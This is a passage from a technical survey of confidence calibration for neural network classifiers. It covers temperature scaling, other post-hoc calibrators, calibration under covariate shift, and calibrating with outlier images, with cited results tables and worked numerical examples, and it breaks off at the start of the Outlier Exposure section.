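Guo and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets and four text datasets. For CIFAR-100, they trained on 45,000 images, fitted $T$ on 5,000 and measured ECE on another 10,000. Fitting $T$ reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 12.7 points to 1.0. For a version trained without randomly skipping layers, ECE fell from 16.5 points to 1.3.

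The table gives some of their results, in percentage points of ECE, next to three calibrators with more parameters.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 21.1 |
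| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | did not converge |
| Newsgroup posts, averaging network | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, yet it corrected most of the error on images. This suggests that these networks were overconfident in much the same way throughout. It was less effective on text, and on a set of Reuters news articles, where the error was already below 1 point, it made the error very slightly worse.

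Those networks are now old. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers, fitting $T$ on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and testing it on another 40,000. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. They kept their lead after temperature scaling, so the lead was not just due to a better average level of confidence. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. After scaling, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.8 to 1.9 points whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images.

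Temperature scaling also corrects underconfident networks by fitting a temperature below 1. Hekler and colleagues report that it largely removes ConvNeXt's underconfidence on familiar images.

### Calibrators with more parameters

Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, multiplies the logit by a number $a$ and adds a number $b$, both fitted to data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by multiplying the logits by a full matrix and adding a constant to each result. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images to fit them. The matrix fitted those images too closely, and ECE on CIFAR-100 rose to 25.5 points. A diagonal matrix did about as well as a single temperature because its fitted entries were nearly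 equal.

Isotonic regression maps the network's probabilities to corrected ones with a step function whose only constraint is that it never decreases. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve instead. Unlike a single temperature, these methods can correct a network that is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, but they need more data. Some versions correct each class separately and can change the predicted class, which may lower accuracy.

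### Choosing training settings on held-out data

Researchers can also look for training settings that produce good probabilities from the start. The settings that give the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. Guo and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights in a 110-layer network and found that calibration kept improving as the penalty rose well beyond the value that gave the best accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues chose most of their networks' training settings by log-likelihood on held-out data, which rewards good probabilities as well as correct answers.

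The label smoothing setting $\alpha$ acts directly on confidence. It is the share of uniform probability mixed into each training label. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss on that example is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 91$, or about 4.5, so training no longer pushes the logits ever further apart.

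The best amount of smoothing depends on the test images. Minderer and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with several amounts and tested them on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing always helped, but the best amount changed with the severity. After they fitted a temperature on clean images, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing seems to have shifted average confidence without making confidence a better guide to correctness, so they recommend leaving it out and fitting a temperature after training.

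### Learning accuracy and calibration together

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the calibrator along with the network. They treat calibration as a two-level problem, in which the calibrator's best settings depend on how the network responds to them. In practice, both parts learn from the same training images and the same cross-entropy loss $L$, but at different speeds:

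$$\theta_{\text{cal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cal}} - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_{\text{cal}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_{\text{net}}} L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f.$$

The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix or extra layers. The recommended version adds nothing to the network and uses its last layer as the calibrator. On CIFAR-100, that layer learned a hundred times more slowly than the rest of the network.

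The method needs no separate calibration set, but it does use held-out familiar images. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the loss on a validation set to choose the two learning rates, and the Brier score on the same set to choose which checkpoint to keep. The table gives accuracy and Brier score (lower is better) for a 101-layer network.

| Test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Slow last layer |
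|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.5%, 0.17 | 90.5%, 0.15 | 89.9%, 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 65.0%, 0.60 | 65.0%, 0.53 | 70.5%, 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 74.3%, 0.45 | 74.3%, 0.41 | 68.8%, 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 45.9%, 0.92 | 45.9%, 0.81 | 44.1%, 0.77 |

The large gain on clean CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because accuracy rose by more than five points, which lowers the Brier score by itself, and the uncorrected network had trained with a different learning rate. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the slow last layer did worse than no correction at all. On corrupted CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone beat every method in the table, with a Brier score of 0.71.

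Learning the temperature jointly did not improve the test loss of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, which was 0.81 with or without the correction. Fitting a temperature on held-out images after training lowered the loss to 0.76.

### One temperature for every input

Calibration data determine $T$, but the network applies it to every input. Suppose the fitted temperature is 2 and an outlier produces a logit gap of 20 between two classes. Scaling reduces the gap to 10, which still gives a confidence of 0.99995. Lowering that confidence to 0.6 would take a temperature of about 49. At that temperature, a familiar image with a gap of 6 would drop from an unscaled confidence of 0.998 to 0.53. Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network's logit gaps can become large enough to produce high confidence at any fixed temperature.

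Covariate shift causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the network from the earlier example, with its fitted temperature of 1.8, gives corrupted images a logit gap of 3 but classifies only 65% of them correctly. After scaling, its confidence is 0.84, which is 19 points too high. The correct temperature for these images would be about 4.8.

A more flexible calibrator has the same problem. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibrators, describes the standard setup as one in which the calibrator receives only the network's predictions. If the network gives an outlier and a familiar image the same probabilities, the calibrator must then give both the same corrected confidence, however many parameters it has.

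Kim and Kwon's comparison suggests that more flexible calibrators can still help under covariate shift. They fitted calibrators on clean images and averaged ECE over clean images and five levels of corruption. For a 201-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average was 12.9 points uncorrected, 9.3 with temperature scaling, 7.4 with splines and 5.8 with a form of isotonic regression that preserves the predicted class. On ImageNet, temperature scaling did better, with an average of 5.5 points compared with 6.4 for both isotonic regression and splines.

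The spline figures need some caution. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, the same paper reports an average error of 7.8 points with splines in one comparison and 15.1 in another. The lower average includes clean images, but that can't account for such a large difference.

Density-aware calibration avoids the restriction by also using the outputs of the network's earlier layers. When Kim and Kwon added it to a version of temperature scaling with extra parameters, the error on corrupted images fell from 12.3 to 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 22.2 to 12.0 on CIFAR-100. Earlier layers can therefore help with corrupted images as well as outliers.

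### Calibration error grows with the shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the classic test of how well calibration on familiar data carries over to corrupted data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The table shows how ECE, in percentage points, varied over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. An ensemble here is ten networks, trained from different random starting weights, whose probabilities are averaged.

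| Data | Corrupted versions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but less as the errors grew. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the median error by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. It made calibration worse on a dataset of online advertisements, where the network predicts whether a user will click. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in this dataset by randomly replacing some of the categories in each record. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

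A temperature fitted on familiar data can also lower confidence on outliers, because a $T$ above 1 lowers confidence on every input. When Ovadia and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities more evenly than any of the other methods they compared. This is a side effect of the fitting procedure, and its size depends on how overconfident the network was on familiar images.

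Minderer and colleagues found the best temperature separately for each severity of corruption. For most networks, it was slightly above 1 on clean images and rose as the corruption got worse. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers lost calibration more slowly than older designs, both before and after temperature scaling.

Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of newer, underconfident models falls under shift, and they interpret this as a sign of robustness. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a family of networks trained with label smoothing and attributed it to underconfidence alone. After they fitted a temperature on clean images, the pattern disappeared and calibration error rose with corruption in every family they tested. Underconfidence probably explains at least part of Hekler and colleagues' result too.

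Temperature scaling failed more completely in recent tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for large pretrained models on clear satellite images, then tested the models on images with simulated cloud. Scaling reduced the error on clear images. At a medium level of cloud, it raised average ECE from 40.0 to 40.3 points for models pretrained on satellite data and from 24.1 to 25.1 for general-purpose models.

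### Fitting on perturbed images

If the calibration images are too clean, one remedy is to corrupt them. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise of random strength to each validation image, keep its label, and fit an ordinary calibrator on the noisy set. The noise lowers the network's accuracy, so the calibrator has to lower confidence as well. Averaged over all their test scenarios and levels of shift, this reduced ECE for every calibrator they tried.

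Tuning on a mix of clean and shifted images improves calibration on the shifted images but worsens it on the clean ones. In the two-class example, the best temperature was 1.8 for clean images and 4.8 for corrupted ones. Fitting one temperature on an equal mix of the two gives about 2.6. Confidence on the corrupted images is then 0.76 against an accuracy of 65%, so the calibration error falls from 19 points to 11. On the clean images, confidence drops to 0.82 while accuracy stays at 90%, so the calibration error rises from zero to 8 points.

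According to Kim and Kwon, the real method has the same drawback, and on entirely clean data it left networks worse calibrated than no correction did. That may be acceptable if the network will often receive shifted images, but if most are clean, the method could do more harm than good. Noisy images also still belong to the network's classes, so the calibrator gets no examples of inputs for which every answer is wrong.

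### Using unlabelled images from the new source

Sometimes the new source is known in advance and only its labels are missing. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, worked out when calibration survives a move to such a source. They assume covariate shift in the strict sense, so $P(Y=k \mid X)$, the probability of class $k$ given the input, is the same in both sources. Let $S$ be the network's list of probabilities for an input. What those probabilities are worth stays the same in the new source if and only if, for every class $k$ and every value $s$,

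$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[P(Y=k \mid X) \,\big|\, S=s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[P(Y=k \mid X) \,\big|\, S=s\big].$$

Covariate shift doesn't spoil calibration if the mix of easy and hard images at each confidence level stays the same. Suppose half the images that get a confidence of 0.8 are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 65% chance. The network is then calibrated at that level. If only one in ten of the images at that level from a new source is easy, accuracy there falls to 68%. If the mix stays half and half, accuracy stays at 80%, however different the images look.

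Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training penalty. An extra output layer, trained on the labelled images, estimates $P(Y=k \mid X)$. The penalty reduces the difference between this layer's average estimates for old and new images at similar confidence. The method needs images from the new source but not their labels.

The hardest digit test applied networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

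| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | New penalty | Calibrated with labels from the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

Temperature scaling reduced the error here by almost nothing. The penalty removed about half the error or more, but the remaining error would still make the confidence useless for most purposes. Older methods often weight each calibration image by how common such images are in the new source relative to the old one. These weights become unstable when the two sources barely overlap, and on LeNet-5 one such method, TransCal, raised the error to 63.7 points.

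The remaining error may come partly from the extra output layer, which was trained on handwritten digits but is then applied to photographs. It would have more trouble with unknown classes, because a softmax cannot give every listed class a probability of zero.

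## Adding outliers to the calibration set

Dong and colleagues' penalty needs images from the new source. Often nobody knows what that source will be, and the only option is to fit a temperature on familiar data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) measured how well this works for networks trained on some subtypes of a broad class and tested on others. For a ResNet-50, temperature scaling cut ECE on the unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, depending on the dataset. On the dataset where it helped least, ECE fell only from 21.7 points to 17.8, although it was 1.4 points on the familiar subtypes.

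Adding some outliers to the calibration set is a remedy that takes little compute and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The outliers give the calibrator examples on which confidence should be low. They don't need to resemble the inputs the network will later receive.

### Refitting the temperature

Roschewitz and colleagues set out the simplest version:

1. Gather some outliers unrelated to the task.
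2. Label each one with the uniform distribution, which is $1/K$ for every class.
3. Pool them with the labelled familiar images in the calibration set.
4. Choose the $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy over the whole pool.

The cross-entropy on an outlier is $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$, which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Outlier Exposure also trains toward a uniform output, but it changes the network's weights, whereas the method here changes only $T$.

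Take the two-class network from the earlier example, which gives every input a logit gap of 4 and gets 90% of familiar images right. On 1,000 familiar images, the fitted temperature is 1.82 and the confidence is 0.90. Now add 100 outliers, which also get a gap of 4. All 1,100 inputs have the same gap, so they must all get the same confidence. The loss is lowest when this confidence equals the average label of the predicted class. That label is 1 for the 900 correct answers, 0 for the 100 wrong ones and 0.5 for each outlier:

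$$\frac{900 + 100 \times 0.5}{1100} = 0.864.$$

A confidence of 0.864 requires a gap of 1.846, so $T$ rises to 4/1.846, or 2.17. The table compares the two temperatures on three kinds of test input.

| Test inputs | Accuracy | Error at $T = 1.82$ | Error at $T = 2.17$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 90% | 0 | 3.6 points |
| Shifted images from known classes | 80% | 10 points | 6.4 points |
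| Outliers | 0% | 90 points | 86.4 points |

Adding outliers here improves calibration on the shifted images and worsens it on the familiar images by the same amount. With 333 outliers instead of 100, the confidence would drop to 0.80, which is right for the shifted images but 10 points too low for the familiar ones. The outliers themselves hardly benefit. With 100 in the set, they still get a confidence of 0.864, although even a two-class softmax could go down to 0.50.

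Outliers lower confidence more when there are more classes, because $1/K$ is smaller. If a ten-class network gave every input the same logits and had the same accuracy, the 100 outliers would lower its confidence to 0.827, making it twice as underconfident on familiar images.

Real inputs have different logit gaps, and the effect of an outlier depends on its own gap. Let $\bar z_i$ be the plain average of the logits of input $i$. Setting the derivative of the pooled loss to zero gives

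$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{familiar}} \Big( \sum_j p_{ij} z_{ij} - z_{iy_i} \Big) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{outliers}} \Big( \sum_j p_{ij} z_{ij} - \bar z_i \Big) = 0.$$

The softmax gives larger logits more weight, so every term in the outlier sum is positive unless all the logits are equal. At the temperature fitted on familiar data alone, the familiar sum is zero, so the total is positive, and only a higher temperature can bring it back to zero. Adding outliers with uniform labels therefore always raises $T$ and pushes the familiar sum below zero, which makes the network underconfident on the familiar calibration images.

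An outlier that already gets nearly equal logits has little effect on $T$. If the 100 outliers in the example had a gap of 1, $T$ would be 1.85, almost the same as without them. With a gap of 8, $T$ would rise to 2.75, which would lower confidence on familiar images to 0.81 but still leave the outliers at 0.95. So the outliers that most need correcting harm calibration on familiar images the most, and a single temperature still gives them higher confidence than the familiar images.

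The increase in temperature may be more useful for newer networks, whose fitted temperature is below 1 because they are underconfident on familiar images. Hekler and colleagues found that under severe corruption, ordinary calibrators could leave such models, most clearly EVA, worse calibrated than they were without correction.

### A separate temperature for each input

Kim and Kwon try to avoid the trade-off by giving each input its own temperature, based on the energy score, which unlike the softmax keeps the overall level of the logits:

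$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Large logits mean low energy. When Kim and Kwon corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, energy tended to rise as accuracy fell, which suggested that energy could help predict whether an answer is right.

The method starts from the ordinary temperature $T_{\text{ts}}$, fitted on familiar images. It then fits two Gaussian curves to the energies in the calibration set. One curve, $P_{\text{correct}}$, describes the images that the network classified correctly. The other, $P_{\text{incorrect}}$, describes the misclassified images together with all the outliers. The temperature for an input $x$ is

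$$T(x) = T_{\text{ts}} - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{incorrect}}(F(x)),$$

where each $P$ is the height of its curve at that energy. An energy typical of correct answers lowers the temperature, and one typical of wrong answers raises it. The two numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are all that remains to fit, and Kim and Kwon choose them to minimise the squared difference between the scaled probabilities and the labels.

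Roschewitz and colleagues' version of the algorithm labels an outlier zero for every class instead of $1/K$. As with the Brier score, both labels lead to the same fit.

Suppose $T_{\text{ts}}$ is 1.8 and both $\theta$s are 5. The energies of correct answers centre on −12 with a standard deviation of 2, and those of wrong answers and outliers centre on −6 with a standard deviation of 3. Two images each have a logit gap of 4 between two classes, so the softmax gives each a confidence of 0.98. The first image has an energy of −12, so its temperature is about 0.9 and its confidence rises to 0.99. The second has an energy of −6, so its temperature is 2.45 and its confidence falls to 0.84.

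Far from the data, at an energy of −40 for example, both curves are practically zero, so the temperature returns to 1.8 and the method becomes ordinary temperature scaling. This is a weakness because a ReLU network's logits grow largest there.

For tuning, Kim and Kwon used 5,000 familiar images and 100 outliers for CIFAR-10, 5,000 and 400 for CIFAR-100, and 12,500 and 3,500 for ImageNet. The outliers were images of house numbers for the CIFAR networks and photographs of textures for ImageNet. The table gives some of the results as ECE in percentage points, averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption. The other methods compared include temperature scaling, splines and several forms of isotonic regression.

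| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Best of six rivals | Energy method, no outliers | Energy method, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-201 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SE-ResNet-50 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-201 | 22.8 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
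| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The energy method had the lowest error for all ten networks that Kim and Kwon tested with outliers. It reduced error more on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. The DenseNet's ECE on that collection was 24.4 points with temperature scaling and 15.2 with the energy method. The improvements were smaller for vision transformers, and one transformer's ECE fell only from 8.7 points to 8.5 on corrupted ImageNet.

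The comparison is flawed, though, because the energy method used outliers during tuning and the six rival methods did not. The results without outliers only partly address this. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet got about four fifths of its improvement over temperature scaling without any outliers, which is evidence for the energy formula. On ImageNet, the formula brought no improvement until Kim and Kwon added outliers, and the rival methods might have improved as much with them.

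### Giving every calibrator the outliers

Roschewitz and colleagues called the comparison "unfair" and ran the experiments it lacked, giving the same outliers to temperature scaling and two forms of isotonic regression, and running the energy method without outliers. They tested all of these on real shifts instead of artificial corruptions.

| Task | Classes | What changes between familiar and shifted images |
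|---|---|---|
| Living17 photographs | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
| Entity30 photographs | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs give way to clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |
| Breast density from mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Disease on chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, class frequencies |
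| Diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs | 5 | Camera, patients, class frequencies |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining, at other hospitals |

The study covers 420 models. For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from random starting weights with each of five losses, for a total of 240 models across all tasks. The other 180 started from large pretrained models.

For every task, the outliers were photographs of textures with uniform labels. Kim and Kwon had given no rule for how many to use. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the number and found that it should depend on the size of the familiar calibration set. The best proportion differed between tasks, but outliers equal to about 10% of the familiar images were a good compromise for most tasks and calibrators. Compared with that proportion, no other amount they tried lowered the error on shifted images without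 raising it on familiar ones. This meant using about 660 textures for Living17 and about 4,300 for the mammograms.

For models trained from scratch, calibrators fitted with outliers gave the best calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. Plain temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent and did at least as well as the energy method. Most of the calibrators, including these two, do not change the predicted classes. The one that can, a form of isotonic regression fitted class by class, tended to lower accuracy.

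A statistical test supports the main finding. Roschewitz and colleagues ranked every combination of training loss and calibrator within each pairing of architecture and dataset, then checked which combinations differed by more than chance. On shifted images, calibrators with outliers differed significantly from those without, but not from one another. This result gives little reason to choose the more complicated method, though it doesn't show that all the calibrators with outliers are equally good, since a test that compares dozens of combinations in pairs will miss modest differences.

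Surprisingly, photographs of bark and fabric can help calibrate a classifier of mammograms. To check whether the outliers had to resemble the task's images, Roschewitz and colleagues plotted the features that a network computed for familiar, shifted and texture images. The textures lay close to the task's own images for some tasks and far away for others, and the outliers helped in both cases. The temperature calculation suggests that resemblance doesn't matter because the outliers only raise a single temperature, which can't encode what textures look like. A higher temperature helps with any shift that leaves the network overconfident.

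Density-aware calibration, which adjusts each temperature using the network's earlier layers, was less dependable. It clearly helped on the mammograms, made some calibrators worse on the tissue slides and made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. Kim and Kwon had also seen mixed results when they combined it with their own method. For a VGG19, the combination lowered ECE from 11.9 to 9.0 points on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but raised it from 6.0 to 7.8 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

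### Getting a similar result during training

Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation did about as well under shift without a calibrator. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the loss that rewards spreading the probability over more classes. Among networks without a calibrator, those trained with both techniques had the lowest ECE on shifted images for seven of the eight tasks, and the lowest Brier score for six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Neither technique was as consistent alone.

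In the statistical test, the raw probabilities of these networks did not differ significantly from those of any calibrator with outliers. After calibration, the choice of training loss hardly mattered. Combining the two methods therefore seems to add little. Someone who controls the training can either change the loss or calibrate with outliers, and someone who receives a trained network can still do the latter.

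This fits the view that much of the benefit comes from lower confidence in general. A loss that discourages extreme probabilities on familiar images produced a similar improvement without using outliers.

### The cost on familiar images

For five of the eight tasks (Living17, Entity30, the retinal photographs, the tissue slides and the chest X-rays), Roschewitz and colleagues saw a trade-off between familiar and shifted images, particularly in ECE. Calibrators with outliers had much lower errors on the shifted images but sometimes substantially higher errors on the familiar ones. The outliers' effect on familiar images was also statistically significant.

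In the two-class example, raising $T$ gains one point on shifted inputs for every point it loses on familiar ones, but only because every input has the same logit gap. Suppose instead that most familiar images have a gap of 10 and most shifted ones a gap of 3. Raising $T$ from 1.82 to 2.17 then lowers confidence by about half a point on the familiar images, from 0.996 to 0.990, and by four points on the shifted ones, from 0.84 to 0.80. A network that is already less sure of shifted images can therefore gain more on them than it loses on familiar ones.

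As with calibrators fitted on noisy images, the trade-off is worthwhile only if shifted images are common enough. In the two-class example, the frequency-weighted average of the errors on shifted and unshifted images falls only if more than half the images are shifted.

### Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones

Roschewitz and colleagues used four pretrained image encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and a fifth, BioMedCLIP, for the medical tasks. They fine-tuned each one on the task before calibrating it. Outliers again improved calibration under shift. Temperature scaling with outliers had the lowest average error across familiar and shifted images on six of the eight tasks. So if both kinds of image count equally, the improvement under shift usually outweighed the worse calibration on familiar images.

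Pretraining also helped under shift, where fine-tuned models had substantially better Brier scores than models trained from scratch, even when the latter used the energy method with its outliers. Part of the difference comes from higher accuracy, which improves the Brier score, but ECE improved too. Model size does not seem to be the cause. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and the same transformer did better when it started from DINOv2's weights.

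### Ensembles reverse the advice

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles by picking three trained models at random and averaging their probabilities. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever calibrator they used. With ensembles, though, adding outliers to the calibration set often made things worse. On the retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, it raised the error on shifted images and raised it even more on familiar ones.

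Averaging already lowers confidence, which probably explains part of this. Suppose three two-class networks each have 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.90, and their mistakes are independent. When all three agree, the ensemble's confidence is 0.90, but its answer is almost certainly right. When one disagrees, the confidence drops to 0.63, although the majority is still right 90% of the time. Over all familiar images, the ensemble has an accuracy of 97% and an average confidence of 0.83, which makes it 14 points underconfident. If fitting the members' temperatures with outliers lowers each member's confidence to 0.864, the ensemble's average confidence drops to 0.80 and the gap grows to 17 points. On shifted images where each member is right 80% of the time, the ensemble is underconfident by 12 points without outliers and by 15 with them.

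Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the true effect will be smaller. The explanation is also incomplete, because outliers did harm even when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the models first and then fitted the temperature to their average.

Calibrating each ensemble member before averaging gave lower errors on shifted images than calibrating the finished ensemble, but usually higher errors on familiar ones. The study's best results on both kinds of image came from fine-tuning the members and calibrating each with ordinary temperature scaling, without outliers, before averaging.

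### Inputs from unknown classes

All eight tasks in the study involve covariate shift. For example, a mammogram from another scanner still shows one of the four density grades. The textures appear only in the calibration set, and Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure confidence on test images from unknown classes. Their result therefore shows that outliers help with shifted images of known classes, although outliers seem better suited to the problem of unknown classes.

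Kim and Kwon tested their method on unknown classes, using outliers from a different collection than the one they tuned on. It gave outliers the lowest confidence of the accuracy-preserving calibrators they compared, but it barely improved the separation between familiar images and outliers. With CIFAR-100 images and textures, the AUROC was 75.0%, only 0.2 points above temperature scaling. On ImageNet, it rose from 81.4% without calibration to 82.3%. The lower confidence on outliers must have come mostly from lower confidence overall, or from changes too small to alter the ranking much.

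*Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets* (Shao, Yang and Ren, 2020) adds an extra class to the calibrator's output to indicate that the classifier is wrong. The calibrator is a small second network that takes the classifier's $K$ logits and returns $K+1$ probabilities $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{K+1}$. In its training data, an input that the classifier gets right keeps its class label, while any input that the classifier gets wrong, including every outlier, has the label $K+1$.

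The classifier's predicted class $\hat y$ stays the same, and its confidence becomes one of two combinations:

$$1 - \sqrt{(1-\mu_{\hat y})\,\mu_{K+1}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\mu_{\hat y}\,(1-\mu_{K+1})}.$$

Both $1-\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\mu_{K+1}$ can estimate the chance that the answer is wrong, and the left-hand formula takes their geometric mean. If the predicted class gets 0.2 and the extra class gets 0.7, the two formulas give 0.25 and 0.24. Unlike an ordinary softmax, either formula can reach zero. Shao and colleagues use a small validation set to choose between them.

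The calibrator for CIFAR-10 had about 1,800 parameters, so it needed more data than a single temperature does. Shao and colleagues mixed 28,000 CIFAR-10 images with 12,000 from CIFAR-100 and set aside 8,000 of these for testing. They counted "truck" as a correct answer for a CIFAR-100 pickup. A simplified version uses one temperature for the known classes and a small network only for the extra class. The table gives ECE in percentage points on test sets that include outliers.

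| Familiar data and network | Outliers | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (simplified version) | CIFAR-100 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Newsgroup posts, averaging network | Two unseen newsgroups, Reuters news | 40.7 | 7.5 | 3.9 |

Shao and colleagues fitted every calibrator on the same mixed data, so their comparison is fair in that respect, unlike Kim and Kwon's. A single temperature still left errors of 7 to 14 points, even with outliers in its calibration set. This agrees with the two-class example, where no temperature could suit both the outliers and the familiar images.

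However, the extra-class method's low errors are easy to overrate. The outliers in the calibration and test sets came from the same collections, so the calibrator was tested on the kinds of outlier it had been fitted to. The familiar images in the CIFAR tests also came from the classifier's own training set, and the classifier got almost all of them right. The calibrator therefore had to do little more than tell memorised images from CIFAR-100 ones. In use, it would also have to handle new images of familiar classes, which the classifier sometimes gets wrong.

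Shao and colleagues did try moving a calibrator to a new kind of data. They trained the simplified version on rotated, shifted and zoomed CIFAR-10 images, then refitted its temperature and last layer for the mix with CIFAR-100, which gave an ECE of 3.1 points. The refit used 520 labelled examples from the new mix, so the result shows that the calibrator can adapt with little labelled data, but not that it works on unseen outliers.

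The extra class can also do harm when no unknown classes are present. On rotated and shifted ImageNet images, VGG16's ECE was almost the same with the extra class (2.4 points) as with temperature scaling (2.5 points). But its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 84.6% to 78.4%.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified Uncertainty Calibration*, added a "none of these" class without using any outliers. They start from a separate score of how unfamiliar an input looks, such as the negative of its largest logit, and assign the highest-scoring 5% of the familiar calibration images to the new class. A small calibrator then learns to turn the score into a logit for that class. Their baseline applies a cut-off to the same score and rejects any input above it with total confidence.

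With "none of these" counted as the right answer for an outlier, the learned version lowered ECE on texture photographs from 29.8 points to 25.7 for an ImageNet classifier with the largest-logit score. On NINCO, whose outliers look more like ImageNet objects, ECE fell from 40.3 to 37.0. ECE on familiar test images also fell slightly, from 6.2 to 5.6.

Changing the score had a much larger effect than changing the calibrator. With a score based on the distance to each class in the network's feature space, the baseline already had an ECE of 18.6 points on NINCO, but 21.4 points on familiar test images. A calibrator cannot learn from relabelled familiar images where real outliers fall on the score.

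## Fine-tuning the network's weights on outliers

If the network gives an outlier and a familiar image the same features, no correction of the logits can separate them. Retraining the weights might, because the network can then learn features that differ between the two. Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues, retrains the weights with one extra term in the training loss.

### The loss and the procedure

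Let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$ on input $x$. Outlier Exposure minimises

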